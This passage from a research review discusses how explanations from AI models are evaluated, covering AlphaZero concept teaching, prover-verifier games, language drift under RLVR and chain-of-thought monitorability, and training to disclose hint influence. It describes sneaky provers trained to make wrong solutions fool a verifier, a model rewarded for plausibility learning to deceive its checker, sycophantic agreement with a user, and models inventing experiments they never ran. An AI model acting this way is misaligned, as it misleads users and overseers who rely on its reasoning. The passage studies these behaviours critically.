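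Training on thousands of texts is very different from reading one, so this doesn't show that a model would get more from DeepSeek-R1's explanation of a particular answer. But in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment, small models read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning directly, and it ranked third of 12. Together, the two studies suggest that a text can be useful to models even though people find it tiring. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks, and one compared DeepSeek-R1 with other models while the other compared its reasoning with rewritten versions.

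People's ratings also don't measure what they could do after reading. Bhambri and colleagues showed participants the answer along with the reasoning and gave them nothing to solve. Some participants may have disliked the long text but still learned more from it.

### Testing what grandmasters learned

Measuring learning requires a test on new problems. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave such a test to four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

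The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. In any position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and prefers one. Write z⁺ for the network's activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The researchers searched for a simple list of weights v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, so the weighted sum of activations is never lower along the preferred continuation. They treated such a v as a concept and collected other positions where the same inequality held. These positions became puzzles, with AlphaZero's choice as the right answer.

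The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it. This version rarely chose the same move as the final version in the concept's puzzles. It practised on some of the puzzles and then tried others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

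Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names for the concepts and no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
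| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is much stronger evidence of learning than a rating, because the puzzles were new and the grandmasters couldn't solve them by remembering AlphaZero's moves.

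The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The result may also be less precise than they suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32, which would put the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero.

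The study also can't show exactly what the grandmasters learned. As the researchers acknowledge, seeing a dozen strange but successful moves may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught the AI student, they compared practice on a concept's puzzles with practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the puzzles helped more. They describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group that studied random positions would have shown whether the concepts themselves mattered.

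Even a clear success with grandmasters would be weak evidence about ordinary chess players. The grandmasters could infer an idea from a sequence of moves because they already knew so much chess. A beginner who saw the same moves might learn nothing.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Schut and colleagues used the AI student as a stand-in for human learners, teaching grandmasters only concepts that it had been able to learn. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts they studied. This is only half of a test of the stand-in, because they never studied the rejected concepts. The AI student's success would be a useful guide to theirs only if they improved on far fewer of the rejected concepts, such as one of 13 rather than eight.

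There is limited evidence from people and models given the same material. In Hong and Roth's study, human and model predictors agreed only about 60% of the time. In Pal and colleagues' study, models had to use the explanations, while human participants only rated them.

A model is most likely to be a good stand-in for the intended reader when it has the same task and lacks the same knowledge. It is hard to find a model that lacks the same knowledge, as the example of the missing creatinine unit shows. A weaker model doesn't necessarily help, because it may lack skills that the reader has. Phi-3-Mini, for example, solved only about 21% of the mathematics problems without help, so it might fail after a clear explanation because of an arithmetic slip that most adults wouldn't make.

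Model readers are therefore more useful for comparing drafts than for deciding whether a finished explanation will work. Small models are inexpensive to run, and if they do much better with one draft than another, the writer has a reason to try that draft on people first. This still assumes that people would rank the drafts in roughly the same order, and the stable rankings that Roytburg and colleagues found are evidence only about models.

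To test that assumption, researchers would have to give people and models the same large set of explanations, including some that the models can't use, and then have both groups solve a new problem without help. For example, after reading an explanation of the man's kidney calculation, each reader could calculate the clearance of a second patient whose lab report gives creatinine in micromoles per litre. The researchers would record, separately for people and models, whether more readers succeeded with each explanation than without it. They would also need to report results for pharmacists and patients separately, since models' results might predict the success of one group and not the other.

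## What happens when models are trained to meet one standard

Training a model to meet one standard for explanations should help it meet another if the two go together, and make it worse at the other if they conflict. Developers mostly train reasoning models to get right answers, because a program can check a final number far more easily than an argument. But a checker that accepts 80 as the answer for the man who weighs 72 kg will reward a response that gives 80 even if its explanation says that weight always cancels.

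### Right answers that people struggled to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

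The time limit makes a solution harder to check just because it is long. People might have coped with the length if they had had ten minutes, so the result applies mainly to quick checking.

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computation in its original training. Each round has two stages:

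1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for right solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's examples change. These now include the wrong solutions that fooled the last verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

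In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The first-round sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. The third-round prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. That was its only mistake, and all its arithmetic was right.

The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for all the solutions in the same batch:

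- If V′ is above 0, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't.
- If V′ is 0 or below, the reward is −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the first solution earns 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. The last two earn −1 even if they are right. The prover therefore loses points for right answers that the verifier scores below average, which may be one reason it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers.

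By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. But OpenAI reports that the prover's accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

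They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was right. This is close to training for plausibility, with a small model as the audience. The prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, after the verifier had trained on such solutions. The contractors didn't get significantly better at judging this prover's solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

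### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the legibility tax may arise because a model has to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrote each solution so that a verifier could check it, keeping the solver's answer.

The translator avoided the loss of accuracy, since its versions had the right answer 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver. A single prover trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time, perhaps partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the texts on people. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

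Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because it kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases. Faithfulness usually also requires an explanation to reflect how the solver reached its answer. If the solver had copied its answer from a hint, the translator could still write a flawless derivation. Separating solving from explaining may therefore produce explanations that are easy to check but reveal little about the solver.

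The translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, and its training may make those answers more persuasive. The translator loses 2 points if the verifier rates its translation as less convincing than average, whether or not the solver was right. If the solver was wrong, the translator also loses points for a more convincing translation, but with four versions per problem this loss can't exceed about 1.7. The reward therefore still favours versions that are more convincing than average.

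### Language drift

Training a model for right answers can also make its text harder for other models to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how far a model's chain of thought departs from ordinary human language. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check. In one example, a trained model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

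They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, either by rewarding right answers or by having the model imitate worked solutions, with five runs of each method. They then cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length, and asked three other models to guess the answer reached by the model that wrote it. These readers never saw the question, and a guess counted as a success if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. This comes very close to testing whether the chains of thought generalise to new readers.

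In a second test, which Sullivan and Koller call "self-legibility", each run of a model read only text from the other four runs of that model, which were trained by the same method on the same problems.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in legibility, other models reading | Difference in legibility, other runs reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
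| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The last two columns give the area between the two methods' legibility curves. A negative number means readers guessed the author's answer less often from the RLVR texts. The signs stayed the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

They think language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Qwen could already solve many of these problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop writing new questions after it had answered. Their explanation fits the results, but with only three models it is hard to separate the effect of the task's novelty from the effects of Qwen's other differences.

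Hiding the question also penalises texts that rely on it. A chain of thought that says "multiply by his weight" is plain English, but a reader who hasn't seen the patient note can't do the multiplication. Runs that imitate the same worked solutions will also write alike, which gives them an advantage when they read each other's text.

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, training for right answers made readers agree more, even when it didn't make them more accurate. This doesn't directly contradict Sullivan and Koller's result. Pal and colleagues' readers saw the question, and the models that wrote the texts had been given further training before the experiment, whereas Sullivan and Koller started from models that had not.

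Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn. They take this to suggest that developers of the most advanced models can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance. The proof doesn't support this, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, but answers correctly 99% of the time whatever it has written. Its drift is

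0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14

If the model's accuracy rises to 99.99%, its drift rises to about 0.60, although its reasoning hasn't changed at all.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model kept the human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong but gave the right answer, it would have changed what the reasoning means. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain language, which is rare on such a problem only because people seldom solve it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, provides better evidence of a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller report that penalizing this mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance.

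### Training a model to disclose hints

A developer can also train for faithfulness more directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict what the author would do if the question changed. With planted hints, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
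2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought written with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to disclose the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The model can't succeed by always attributing its answer to the hint, because the simulator would wrongly predict a change of answer when the hint made no difference.

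Hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to questions from MMLU, a general benchmark, about 35% of the time. A simulator that never predicted a change would therefore be right about 65% of the time without detecting any changes. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts score a simulator by multiplying the share of changed answers it detects by the share of unchanged answers it recognises, then taking the square root. A simulator that never predicts a change scores √(0 × 1) = 0.

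The main result is a gain of 35 percentage points, and gains on four other datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. Predictions made from the answer alone didn't improve, so the gains came from the text.

One question asks whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, reasoning that the offence was minor. This chain of thought mentions the user's opinion but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't mention the opinion. After training, the model argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before.

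The new text is more faithful, but the answer is no better. The text is also less likely to lead a reader to the model's conclusion, because its moral arguments support the opposite one. It is more useful to an auditor looking for flattery, but it fails the original reader-based standard.

Training helped with hints the model had never seen, but much less with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

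Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary changes to questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, with no improvement on MMLU. On two of the other four datasets, the simulator did better because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its chain of thought became more informative. Training on hints didn't help with ordinary changes, or vice versa, so the models learned something much narrower than how to report their reasons.

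The training usually lowered the models' accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for right answers would prevent this, so the drop is weak evidence that faithfulness and accuracy conflict.

### Better predictions, but not always better explanations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of causes, using CHIVE's records of how prompt edits had changed real behaviour. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change what they had just done. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits to new conversations, including some from a different source. After training, they predicted these effects about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations with no special training.

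The training also helped with hints, which it hadn't covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

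These gains probably don't come from the models having special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific but wrong claims about edits.

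One likely reason is that the explanations used for training cited experiments that an investigator had run. The trained model had run none, but it could still learn to write as if it had. A wrong detail may lead a strong predictor to abandon a correct prediction it had already made from reading the conversation, while a weak predictor has fewer correct predictions to abandon. A developer who tested the explanations only on weak predictors would therefore conclude that the training had worked.

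### How the choice of test affects the results

These experiments measured what readers could do with explanations, not how convincing people found them. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation. Sun proposes two methods for writing explanations that are faithful but also concise, coherent and helpful, and says it is still challenging to achieve several of these qualities at once.

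There is no reason to expect people's ratings of explanations to follow faithfulness closely. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation gives her income as the reason. Training that corrected the explanation would make it much more faithful, but people might find it no clearer or more sensible than before.

When the reward didn't depend on a reader, answers became more accurate but harder to check. These goals don't have to conflict, because the helpful prover became more accurate than the original model without becoming harder to check. It is still uncertain how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. Kim and Lee found almost no loss, but they didn't show that people could follow the result.

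Faithfulness and prediction accuracy rose together on planted hints partly by definition, because Hase and Potts count a chain of thought as faithful if it lets the simulator predict correctly. It would be more informative to use a test that doesn't depend on the simulator, such as deleting the sentence about aligning with the user's perspective and checking whether the model still says that eating the donut was fine. If it does, the sentence may be an accurate report without being a cause of that answer.
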